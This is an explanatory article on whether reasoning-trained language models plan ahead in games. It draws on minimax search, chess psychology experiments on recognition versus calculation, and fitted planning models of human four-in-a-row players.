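# Do gains in language model reasoning transfer to domains that need lookahead?

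## Lookahead, pattern recognition and what counts as transfer

Lookahead, or search, means choosing an action by working out possible future actions and replies and comparing where they lead. Pattern recognition means choosing or judging an action based on similar situations met before, without working out the action's consequences. Skilled chess players and most chess programs use both.

Since 2024, developers have trained many large language models to reason at length before they answer, and these models have improved very fast in mathematics and programming. Researchers have mainly used board games to test whether a model that can complete a long proof can also think several steps ahead in a game or a project. Board games suit this test because their rules are short and fixed, a strong program can grade every move, and an experimenter can set up positions that nobody has seen before.

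### Search trees and minimax

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer chess. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. A search tree starts at the current position and branches into the available moves, the replies to each of them, and so on. Planning depth is the number of plies in the line of play a player considers.

Chess has too many possible games for any player to search them all. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and 10^120 for a game of 40 moves. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical player therefore has to stop searching early and use a heuristic evaluation, which is an estimate that scores a position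 from its visible features. Shannon's example counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's total, and makes small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Other games need other features. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied four-in-a-row, in which two players compete to line up four pieces, and used unblocked groups of two, three and four pieces and closeness to the centre of the board.

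A small example shows what search adds to such an estimate. White and Black have equal material, and White can make one of two captures. Move A takes a knight. Move B takes a black pawn one step from the far edge, where it would be promoted to a queen. Black can't capture anything in reply, and the evaluation counts only material.

| White's move | Value judged at once | If Black promotes the pawn | If Black plays anything else | Backed-up value |
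|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the knight | +3 | −5 | +3 | −5 |
| B: take the pawn | +1 | impossible | +1 | +1 |

Promotion changes the count by 8 points in Black's favor, because Black gives up a pawn worth 1 and gains a queen worth 9. A player who judges only the next position compares +3 with +1 and picks A. A player who looks one ply further expects Black to choose the reply that is worst for White, so they value A at −5 and B at +1, and pick B.

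This procedure is minimax backup. If h(s) is the heuristic value of a position s and V(s) is its backed-up value, then V(s) equals h(s) at the end of a considered line. Earlier in the line, V(s) is the highest V among the positions one ply later if the player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. The calculation works back from the far end of the tree to the first move.

Chen and colleagues call a player "myopic" if the player applies h to the position after each candidate move and ignores everything beyond it. They also describe an intermediate player who mixes the immediate value with the backed-up one. If that player gives the deeper positions a weight γ between 0 and 1, move A scores 3 − 8γ and move B scores 1, so the player switches to B once γ exceeds one quarter. A player may therefore foresee the promotion and still choose wrongly by giving it too little weight.

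Two plies may not be enough either. If White could capture the new queen at once, the score of −5 for move A would be badly wrong. Shannon gives the example of a queen exchange, in which White is a queen ahead for exactly one ply. An evaluation means little in the middle of a series of captures, so a good searcher follows forcing lines until the position settles before evaluating it. Good lookahead therefore depends on which lines a player extends as well as how far the longest one runs.

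### Strong moves without search

A player can also find move B without search. Shannon considered a machine that looks up every position in a "dictionary" and plays the move listed there. It would play perfectly without calculating anything during the game, but chess has roughly 10^43 positions, too many for a complete dictionary. A partial one is practical, and Shannon remarked that masters play their openings from memory in this way. Beyond the opening, he credited them with knowing hundreds or thousands of standard situations, which steers their calculation toward promising lines. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had by then recorded masters thinking aloud.

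Neural networks can recognize patterns well beyond a fixed list of positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that, without explicit search, plays fast chess at grandmaster level against people. The strength of its moves cannot establish whether something like lookahead happens inside the network.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, make this point about chess research as a whole. Of the 84 groups of studies they classified, 63 examined how an agent selects its move, while 24 dealt with calculation or search and 17 with longer-range planning. Chess engines make move quality easy to measure, so researchers tend to use it as a proxy for the process behind the move. Playing whole games badly also doesn't show that a system calculates badly, since it may calculate well in single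 positions but lose because it cannot keep up that standard for forty moves.

Two measures of playing strength recur in this research, Elo rating and centipawn loss. An Elo rating is computed from game results and predicts how players in one pool will score against each other. It has no fixed meaning outside that pool. For example, a network trained by Ruoss and colleagues reached 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess, but 2299 against other programs. Centipawn loss is how much worse a chosen chess move is than the engine's best move, measured in hundredths of a pawn.

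*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) defines centipawn loss as the engine's evaluation before a move minus its evaluation after it, limited to between 0 and 1,000. It treats a loss below 10 as about as good as the engine's choice and a loss well above 100 as a blunder. In the example above, move A has a loss of 600. Move B has a loss of 0, whether the player calculated the promotion or just remembered that such pawns are dangerous. An illegal move is scored as 1,000 because, under the rules the paper applies, it loses the game immediately. A model's average loss can therefore fall because it makes fewer illegal moves, even if it chooses no better among legal ones. Pleiss and colleagues sensibly report the rate of illegal moves separately.

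### Reasoning models and their traces

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the variant that matters most for mathematics and coding, in which automatic checkers, rather than human raters, supply the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. For its mathematics problems, a program reads the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known answer. For code, a checker can run the program against tests.

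DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero without any human-written examples of reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards depended only on whether the result was correct and whether the output followed the required format, which placed the reasoning between special tags. These rewards do not check whether the steps are sound or whether the answer depends on them. If a model writes out six plies of analysis but then plays the move that looked best at first glance, it earns the same reward for a correct move as it would if it had used the analysis to choose it.

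A reasoning trace is the text of a model's intermediate steps. Traces are unusually useful for studying lookahead because a trace from a game often lists the moves and replies under consideration, and a researcher can rebuild a search tree from it. Human players leave no such record unless someone asks them to think aloud. However, a trace that looks like search may not be what determined the move. Developers of closed models also generally withhold the full text. Chen and colleagues could analyse only 14 of the 27 models in their tournament because the proprietary ones returned summaries that left out the intermediate steps.

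According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and the main advances are in complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists games among the checkable domains, with the win or loss as the reward, alongside mathematics, code, formal logic and factual questions. Game scores are therefore harder to interpret, because if a developer has trained a model on chess, better chess is the intended result of that training rather than a sign of transfer, and outsiders can seldom see what the training contained.

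### Transfer, and four routes to a better move

Transfer is improvement in one domain that follows from training or improvement in another. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related domains, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. Studying algebra to get better at geometry is an attempt at near transfer, while studying it to improve one's Chinese is an attempt at far transfer. Psychologists have often asked whether chess lessons make children better at mathematics. For language models, the question is mostly whether gains in mathematics and code carry over to games. This also appears to be far transfer, but the distance is hard to judge from outside. A hard proof also involves trying a line, seeing where it leads and going back, so mathematics and games might both require lookahead.

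Suppose an older model chose move A in the example and its successor, after more training in mathematics, chooses move B. At least four changes could explain the difference.

The new model may have more information about the game. Its training text may have contained a similar position, or a manual's warning about pawns close to promotion, which it now uses to choose a move. Or it may track the board more reliably. A language model usually receives the position as a line of letters and digits, and if it loses track of the black pawn while processing that line, more reasoning won't reveal the threat. In Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey, 20 of the 28 groups of studies on language models dealt with how models represent the board and the rules.

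Better judgement of positions would also lead the model to pick move B. An evaluation that deducts five points for an enemy pawn about to promote gives move A a value of −2 immediately, so a myopic player using it picks B. Finally, the model may search deeper and use the result, which is the only one of these changes that is a gain in lookahead. Here, the model would work out that the pawn promotes, carry the −5 back to move A and reject A.

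Gains in knowledge, position tracking and judgement are useful and may count as transfer too, but they do not show that the model plans further ahead. For example, learning to keep track of intermediate results in long calculations could well help a model follow a chessboard. These abilities are also hard to separate from lookahead. Each imagined move changes the board, so a model that tracks positions poorly will search poorly. A model that judges positions well also gets more out of a shallow search. An experiment on lookahead therefore has to hold knowledge, tracking and judgement constant, or measure them separately.

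### The rival hypotheses

Researchers disagree about whether language models plan at all. Chen and colleagues describe two camps. One holds that a system that produces text one piece at a time cannot support the systematic search and backtracking that planning needs. The other points to the success of reasoning models in competitive programming, mathematics and strategic games. Chen and colleagues note that both camps argue mainly from results. The narrower question of what the gains in reasoning consist of has three main candidate answers.

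One possibility is that a general planning ability transfers. On this view, training on mathematics and code teaches a model to list options, follow each one and compare the outcomes in any domain whose rules it knows. A better reasoner should then search deeper in games it never trained on, act on what it finds, and keep much of its advantage in unfamiliar positions.

Reasoning gains may also come from spending more computation on stored knowledge. A long reasoning trace lets a model recall relevant material, check it against the position and correct mistakes, which helps most when there is a lot to recall. Pleiss and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved chess play, but the relative gain per token (the small unit of text that a model reads and writes) shrank as positions became less familiar. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A player who truly searches would also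 do somewhat worse in unfamiliar positions, because the estimates at the end of each line of play depend on experience too.

The last candidate is that separate domains rely on separate skills. This idea goes back to the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who theorized that transfer depends on the features two domains share. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* explains that their theory predicts frequent near transfer and rare far transfer. Evidence from people supports this. Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants and estimated the far-transfer effect of cognitive training at zero after accounting for placebo effects and publication bias. Language models may not learn as people do, however.

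There is also some evidence from models, and it is mixed. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models on tic-tac-toe and found that their moves improved greatly while strategic concepts such as forks (double threats) remained weakly represented inside them, which suggests that the models adapted to that particular task. By contrast, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics problems did, which would not be expected if these skills were isolated from one another. Neither study tested lookahead in a game the model had not trained on.

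The hypotheses' predictions differ most for a model with extra training in mathematics and code but none in games. If the model has gained a general planning ability, it should improve both at chess and at an obscure game whose rules it has just read. If it is applying more computation to stored knowledge, it should improve at chess, which people have written about extensively, but hardly at all at the obscure game. If skills are separate, its play should change little in either game until someone trains it on that game. A real model could combine all three, in proportions that vary by game.

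## Chess experiments on memory and search in human players

Psychologists have tried since the 1930s to separate knowledge from calculation in chess players. Either can produce a strong move, so experimenters had to record other evidence, such as what players said as they thought, how much of a position they remembered, or how well they played in a hurry.

Chess ratings give these experiments a common scale. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, put masters at about 2200 Elo, international masters at 2400 and grandmasters at 2500, with roughly 200 points between classes of player. In chess, "experts" rank just below masters.

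### De Groot's thinking-aloud experiments

Adriaan de Groot was a psychology student and an active international player when he began his experiments. Between 1938 and 1943 he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament, saying everything they thought along the way. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. As de Groot recalls in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), he expected masters to choose better moves, which they did, and to calculate deeper, which they did not. His averages for five grandmasters and five experts, all looking at the same position, show how similar the two groups were:

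| Measure | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line, in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in total | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| De Groot's rating of the chosen move | 8.2 | 5.2 |

Four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, but none of the five experts did. De Groot attributed the difference to experience. He thought a grandmaster sees the central problem of a position at once and analyses lines that matter, whereas an expert finds the problem slowly or misses it.

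This interpretation is reasonable, but the depth figures support it only weakly. Individual players' longest lines ranged from 3 to 10 plies, and with five people in each group, de Groot could easily have missed a true difference of two or three plies. He also compared strong players with very strong ones, so the table can't show whether beginners search less. And a spoken record leaves out any calculation too quick to put into words.

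The transcripts also showed that people search differently from a program running minimax. Players kept returning to lines they had already examined, a habit de Groot called progressive deepening, and they rarely looked at more than a hundred positions before choosing a move. Later studies by Charness and by Pertti Saariluoma found that about one imagined move in ten skips a side's turn, as if to see what would happen if the opponent did nothing.

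De Groot suspected that the grandmaster's advantage arises in the first few seconds, before much calculation can happen. In 1944 he tested this by showing four players positions from little-known master games, mostly for 2 to 10 seconds each, and asking them to reconstruct the positions from memory. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the available points, an expert earned 68% and a weaker player 51%. After five seconds with one 22-piece position, Euwe placed every piece correctly and had begun to work out who was winning. The expert placed 17 pieces correctly but thought the two sides had equal material, and so missed the main feature of the position. De Groot tested only one player at each level, so the exact percentages mean little, but scores dropped sharply below master level.

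### Chunks and random positions

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied three players, ranging from a master to a novice, on two tasks. In one, the players copied a position that stayed in view, and their glances back at it marked where one group of pieces ended and the next began. In the other, they rebuilt a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds, and long pauses marked the boundaries between groups. If a player placed several pieces within two seconds of each other, and the pieces were related in the game, Chase and Simon inferred that the player remembered them as a single unit, or chunk.

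When the pieces in the memory task were scattered at random over the board, the master's advantage almost disappeared. A generally good memory would have helped with random boards too, so the advantage must have come from familiarity with positions that occur in play.

Chase and Simon built their chunking theory of chess skill on this result. According to the theory, strong and weak players have similar short-term memories, but strong players have many more chunks in long-term memory. Each chunk is linked to information such as a move to try, a plan to follow or a judgement of who stands better. Recognizing a chunk brings this information to mind, which would explain how masters find good moves with little search. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer simulation of recall to estimate that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns.

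The recall experiments support only part of this theory. They show that masters store familiar patterns, but not that these patterns supply the moves, because remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move. A player could acquire a good memory for positions as a by-product of years of calculation. Three players were also too few to say much about how large chunks are or how they vary with skill.

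The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that the estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 chunks was too high, because one chunk could cover the same arrangement of pieces anywhere on the board. Saariluoma tested this by swapping quarters of the board, and Fernand Gobet and Simon tested it with mirror images. Both changes affected recall, so players seem to remember pieces on particular squares and cannot freely reuse a pattern elsewhere.

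### Templates and the small advantage on random boards

Two findings did not fit the original theory, which assumed that short-term memory holds about seven chunks and that storing a new one in long-term memory takes about eight seconds. Charness gave players another task between seeing a position and recalling it. This should have cleared their short-term memory, but they recalled the position almost as well as without it. Masters also talk about whole positions as familiar types, which is hard to explain if chunks contain at most six or seven pieces.

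That limit on chunk size came partly from the apparatus. Chase and Simon's players moved real pieces, and a hand can hold only a few at once. In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon repeated the work on a computer and found much larger chunks in masters and grandmasters, averaging up to 17 pieces.

Gobet and Simon revised the theory to fit the evidence. In their template theory, chunks that a player often sees grow into templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. For example, a template might contain the pawns and castled king of a common opening, with a slot for a bishop that may stand on any of several squares. A player who recognizes the core only has to fill in the slot, which is much faster than storing a new pattern. Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) proposes that templates help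 calculation as well as recall, by letting a player store information from a line quickly, search among types of position as well as individual moves, and restore details that fade from the imagined board.

The theory also explains a correction to the random-board result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) showed that stronger players remember random positions slightly better. Most earlier studies had tested too few people to detect such a small effect. According to Gobet and Charness, the advantage remains whether players see the board for one second or sixty. This is probably because a random board contains a few familiar fragments by chance, and a player who knows more patterns recognizes more of them. Gobet and Simon's computer simulations of pattern learning produced the same small advantage. Scattering the pieces therefore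 weakens recognition without removing it, which also matters when researchers give random positions to language models.

### Holding's case for search

In a 1985 book and a 1992 paper, Holding argued that chunking theory gave calculation too small a role. He said that de Groot's samples were too small, that many chunks consist of pawns and suggest few moves, and that recognizing the position on the board gives a player no information about the positions reached by looking ahead. He proposed that skill rests instead on search, evaluation and general knowledge.

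Holding's best evidence came from an experiment he ran with Robert Reynolds in 1982. They showed players semi-random positions for eight seconds, asked them to recall the pieces, and then gave them a few minutes to find the best move. Stronger players recalled no more than weaker ones but still chose better moves. Holding and Reynolds reasoned that if the positions contained too few familiar patterns to help memory, something other than recognition must have produced the better moves.

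Richard Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment in 1999 and added a second recall test after the players had chosen a move. Stronger players again had no advantage in the first test, but they did in the second. Schultetus and Charness concluded that the stronger players had formed new patterns while thinking, and that these patterns helped them choose. But because the second test came after the search, the better memory could equally have been a result of good search, since someone who has calculated accurately for several minutes will know where the pieces are. Neither version of the experiment shows whether the new patterns or the good search came first.

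Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, answered Holding point by point. They agreed that the original theory had underestimated the size of chunks and the speed of long-term storage. They accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, but not that they consider more alternatives. They rejected the claim that chunking theory leaves out search, because Chase and Simon had described recognition as operating at every step of a calculation.

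Later measurements of depth partly support both sides. Studies that included weaker players did find differences in search, and Charness suggested that depth increases with skill up to expert level and then levels off. He also followed one Canadian player whose rating rose from 1600 to 2300 over nine years with no significant increase in depth. Depth may even fall among the strongest players. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, a Chess.com article, reports figures from Saariluoma's 1990 study of tactical positions, in which masters looked at 52 positions and reached a depth of 5.1 moves, while international masters and grandmasters looked at 23 and reached 3.6.

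A player who can judge a position accurately after three moves has no reason to continue to five, so the depth a player uses in one position is a poor measure of the depth the player could reach. It would therefore be odd to conclude from the depth they use that grandmasters are worse at calculating than masters. To measure how deeply players can calculate, an experimenter would need positions that nobody can judge correctly without calculating a line of known length.

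Saariluoma's other experiments show how much calculation depends on familiar material. With Virpi Kalakoski, he found that players solved a tactical combination more easily when it appeared in a normal game position than when the surrounding pieces were placed randomly. When a position contained both a typical winning combination and a shorter but unusual one, strong players tended to choose the typical one and miss the shorter win. A player who searched all lines to an equal depth would have found the shorter win first.

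### Playing with little time

Researchers can also try to separate recognition from search by shortening the time limit. Recognition takes moments and search takes longer, so a shorter limit should remove most of the search and leave recognition largely intact. If strong players still play well, the argument goes, recognition must account for most of their strength. This argument works only if the limit does remove most of the search and there is some estimate of how badly a player who relied on search would do.

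Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) examined simultaneous matches that the world champion Garry Kasparov played against teams of four to eight strong players, many of them grandmasters. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament game, yet his results were only slightly below his usual level and would have placed him among the six or so best players in the world. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition mattered more than looking ahead.

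Lassiter (2000), in *The Relative Contributions of Recognition and Search-Evaluation Processes to High-Level Chess Performance*, took the opposing view, and critics asked how much Kasparov's results had varied. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, added four more matches and reported the variation. Kasparov's median performance rating was 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points, the width of a skill class. Nobody measured how much Kasparov was calculating, so he may have calculated less than usual but still more than his opponents could.

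Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used results from many more players, in three samples of blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the normal time. Burns also predicted that reducing the time for search would narrow the gaps between players, and that this effect would be weaker at higher skill levels. The results matched both predictions, which is evidence that search matters too, and Burns wrote that search is undoubtedly important.

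The 81% can't be read as recognition's share of chess skill, because people who calculate quickly and accurately will do so in blitz too. Five minutes for a game of about 38 moves leaves nearly eight seconds per move. Gobet's computer model of human search allows two seconds for each imagined move, so a blitz player has time to imagine about four before each move. Practice presumably improves both recognition and search. If so, blitz results would predict ratings well even if skill in slow games depended mostly on search.

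Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared the same grandmasters in classical games, where they had about three minutes per move, and rapid games, where they had less than thirty seconds. A chess program counted blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice. Grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in rapid games played without seeing the board. Chabris and Hearst considered the increase from classical to rapid substantial and took it as evidence that search matters.

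In reply, Gobet pointed out that blunders had risen by only 36.5% after a sixfold cut in thinking time. He would have expected a larger increase if search were the key to skill and players searched in proportion to the time they had. He also noted that nobody had measured how often weaker players blunder, so there was no baseline for judging what counts as "substantial". Finally, he objected that a program that counts large tactical mistakes misses the small errors that decide many top games.

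Gobet is right about the standard of comparison, but the argument from the sixfold cut in thinking time is weaker than it looks. Search trees grow exponentially, so a player who considers four moves at every ply and has one sixth of the time loses only about 1.3 plies of depth (4^1.3 is roughly 6). A grandmaster who relied heavily on search could lose one ply and blunder only a little more often, so a rise of about a third in blunders is compatible with either theory.

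Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared the first move a player thought of with the move the player chose after deliberating. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, list this among several studies in which both experts and novices made better moves when they had more time. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts' strength comes entirely from what they see at first glance. But the improvement may not all come from search because, as Gobet argued, extra time also gives a player more opportunity to recognize patterns, including patterns in imagined positions.

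The effect of time pressure also depends on the type of position. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) asked players for a quick choice and then a considered one, both in tactical positions, which depend on the next few moves, and in strategic ones, which depend on longer-term advantages. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions, especially under time pressure.

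It is less clear whether time pressure hurts strong players less than weak ones. Van Harreveld and colleagues (2007) tested the idea that strong players rely more on fast processes in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*. According to *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, an online forum discussion of their work, blunders clearly increased in blitz, and the relative increase was greater for skilled players because weaker ones blunder often anyway. The comparison could change if we measured the absolute increase instead. For example, a player who goes from one blunder to two has a 100% increase, while a player who goes from ten to thirteen has only a 30% increase but makes three additional blunders.

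### When players stop to think

Russek and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. Instead of limiting players' time, they studied how players chose to spend it in over 12 million games on Lichess. For each position, they used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain by calculating. They took the move the engine prefers after a search of depth 1, called m₀ here, and the best move it finds by searching to depth 15, m*. If U(m) is the chance of winning after move m, as judged by the deep search, then

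benefit of computation = U(m*) − U(m₀).

In the earlier example of the promoting pawn, the benefit is the difference in winning chances between move B and move A. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer where the benefit was larger, under every time limit on the site. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was stronger in higher-rated players, though Russek and colleagues call this increase modest. It also held when they replaced the depth-1 engine with a model that imitates weaker players. They needed this check because the engine's evaluations might resemble the first impressions of strong players.

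A player cannot know the benefit of calculating before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good at first and their true values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players slowed down in uncertain positions even when calculation would not have changed the best move. A quick judgement of the position seems to influence whether a player calculates.

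These are correlations, and thinking time is hard to interpret because players decide for themselves when to stop. Neuroscience News describes a study of professional games in which faster moves tended to be better, even after the researchers accounted for the complexity of the position. Silicon Canals explains that the same players made better moves when they had more time overall. Their slower moves were worse because they thought longest when no good move had yet become clear, not because thinking harmed their play.

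*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by studying two positions, each of which had occurred more than 12,000 times under various time limits. The benefit of computation was zero in one position and about 0.15 in the other. Players chose better moves in longer games only in the position where computation could help. Weaker players improved the most there, because stronger players already chose well in the fastest games. A strong player may therefore be better at noticing which positions need thought, but also need less thought in any given position. Two positions are a small sample, and players choose their own time limits, so those who prefer long games may differ in other ways.

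### How recognition directs search

People calculate far too slowly to search the way engines do. Charness estimated that moderately skilled players generate about four moves per minute in analysis, whereas Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of positions per second. A human player has to ignore nearly all possible continuations, so the quality of the search depends on which ones the player examines.

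Eye movements show that this selection begins before players have had time to calculate much. Charness and colleagues tracked players' eyes as they chose a move and found that experts' first five glances were more likely than weaker players' to land on squares that a strong international master had marked as relevant. Five glances take little more than a second.

In Chase and Simon's account, players use pattern recognition to select moves throughout a calculation. After imagining a move, a player sees the resulting position in the mind's eye and recognizes patterns that suggest the next move to consider. Gobet built a computer model of this account, called SEARCH. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's knowledge, the model draws 62% of the moves it considers from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from slower general rules. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and no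 one has observed them in grandmasters. In the model, depth is an unreliable sign of skill because patterns suggest moves that extend a line but also supply judgements that end one early. On balance, average depth keeps rising with skill, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

Evidence that stronger players search deeper is therefore not evidence against recognition, or vice versa. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, still treat the relative importance of the two as an open question, and they welcome evidence from van Opheusden and colleagues that players of a simpler, unfamiliar board game search deeper as they improve. The chess experiments support the view that players use recognition to find candidate moves and evaluate the resulting positions, and use calculation to test those moves and sometimes reject them.

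## Models fitted to the moves of human players

Spoken reports leave out quick calculation, and time limits affect recognition as well as search. Some psychologists have therefore tried to infer search from the moves people play. They write a program that chooses moves by a known mixture of evaluation and search, adjust its settings until it plays like a particular person, and use those settings to estimate how that person thinks. For example, if someone avoids traps that close after two plies but falls into traps that close after four, a shallow search will imitate them better than a deep one. But good evaluation can also help a player avoid a trap, so the psychologists have to estimate both evaluation and search from the same moves.

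Chess is poorly suited to this method because researchers have struggled to predict individual players' moves. Most planning tasks in psychology are simple enough to model but end after a few steps, so nobody can plan deeply in them. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game of intermediate complexity, the four-in-a-row game that Chen and colleagues later gave to language models. Players can place a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and a line of four can run in any direction. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions.

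### How the model chooses a move

The model's heuristic evaluation counts four patterns: two adjacent pieces with room to grow into four, two separated pieces with the rest of their line of four empty, three pieces with the fourth square empty, and a completed four. It also rewards pieces near the centre. The value of a position s, from Black's side, is

h(s) = w₀ · centre(s) + c_B · Σ wᵢfᵢ(s, Black) − c_W · Σ wᵢfᵢ(s, White) + noise

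Here fᵢ is the number of patterns of type i that a player has, wᵢ is that pattern's weight, and centre(s) measures whose pieces are closer to the middle. The multipliers c_B and c_W let a pattern count differently for the player whose turn it is, because that player can win immediately with three in a row, while the opponent's three can still be blocked.

The model then builds a search tree by best-first search, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides. In one illustration, Black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first and finds a reply by White that reduces its value to 0.3. Minimax backup carries the 0.3 back to the first move, so the second now looks better and the model extends it next. At each step the model also prunes any move that scores too far below the best alternative. After each step, the search stops with a fixed probability.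 The resulting tree can be deep along a few lines and omit most of the others.

To reproduce human mistakes, the model adds random noise to every evaluation and occasionally plays a random move. Before each search, it also randomly selects some patterns to leave out of every evaluation in the tree. This represents a lapse of attention and explains how a player can miss an immediate win.

The model has ten adjustable parameters. For each person, van Opheusden and colleagues ran it many times in the positions that person had faced to find the parameter values that made the person's moves most likely. They reduced the results to three measures. Planning depth is the average length of the line the model considers best, measured over 5,482 test positions. The feature drop rate is the chance of overlooking a pattern. Heuristic quality is the correlation between the model's evaluations and the true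 results under perfect play. The test positions are the same for everyone, so planning depth depends only on the fitted parameters, mainly the chance of stopping. It describes the model that best imitates a person, and nobody has observed the person calculating to that depth.

### Testing the model

Van Opheusden and colleagues first fitted the model to the moves of 40 people playing against each other. It correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves not used in the fitting. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that pattern weights, tree search and overlooked patterns were all essential for predicting people's choices. The predictions of versions with and without search differed most in positions with several reasonable moves that only calculation could tell apart. In one such position, the version without search preferred a losing move, while the full model found a draw that depended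 on a forced sequence of ten moves.

The researchers also tested the model on other kinds of behaviour. When people chose between two moves in a given position, it predicted 58.6% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The trees it built, with an added rule for stopping once the decision was unlikely to change, predicted how long people took to move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares the model searched matched those the players looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. The match was strongest for the nearest moves but extended to squares up to seven plies into the model's preferred line. These results are useful because the model was fitted only to moves. But players may also look at a square because they notice a pattern there, so the eye movements don't prove that they were calculating.

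Prediction accuracy alone is weak evidence of search. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023), a neural network with no explicit search predicted 41.7% of moves by people playing the game on their phones, while the search model predicted 34.9%. The network had trained on almost ten million games, so it could have learned which moves people's calculations usually lead to without doing those calculations itself. The evidence that people search therefore comes mainly from the comparison with a model without a tree and from the tests of thinking time and eye movements.

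Comparison with the network also revealed a flaw in the search model, which sometimes pruned the only move that blocked an immediate loss because an attacking move elsewhere scored higher. People did not systematically make this mistake. Kuperwajs and colleagues added a weight for immediate threats and a preference for opening in the corners, but these changes closed only about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network. People's choices evidently have other regularities that the model does not capture.

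### What changes with practice

In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart. They gained 90 Elo points on average between the first session and the last. Van Opheusden and colleagues divided the gain among their three measures:

| Change | Contribution in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Deeper planning | +36 (± 11) |
| Fewer overlooked patterns | +46 (± 12) |
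| Pattern weights | −7 (± 4) |

About 15 points remain unexplained. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether planning or attention contributed more, but both clearly helped. Estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply over the whole experiment. Players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so more thinking time does not explain the greater depth.

The pattern weights did not improve, perhaps because these players already had a good idea of what each pattern was worth. Results from a phone app support this explanation. Van Opheusden and colleagues analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users who had each played at least 100 games. The users' heuristic quality started lower than that of the laboratory players (0.48, compared with 0.53) and improved with practice. They also overlooked fewer patterns, and their planning depth rose by nearly one ply between games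 1–20 and games 81–100, so planning deepens with practice outside the laboratory too. In a game such as chess, where many important features are not obvious, better evaluation would probably account for more of a player's progress.

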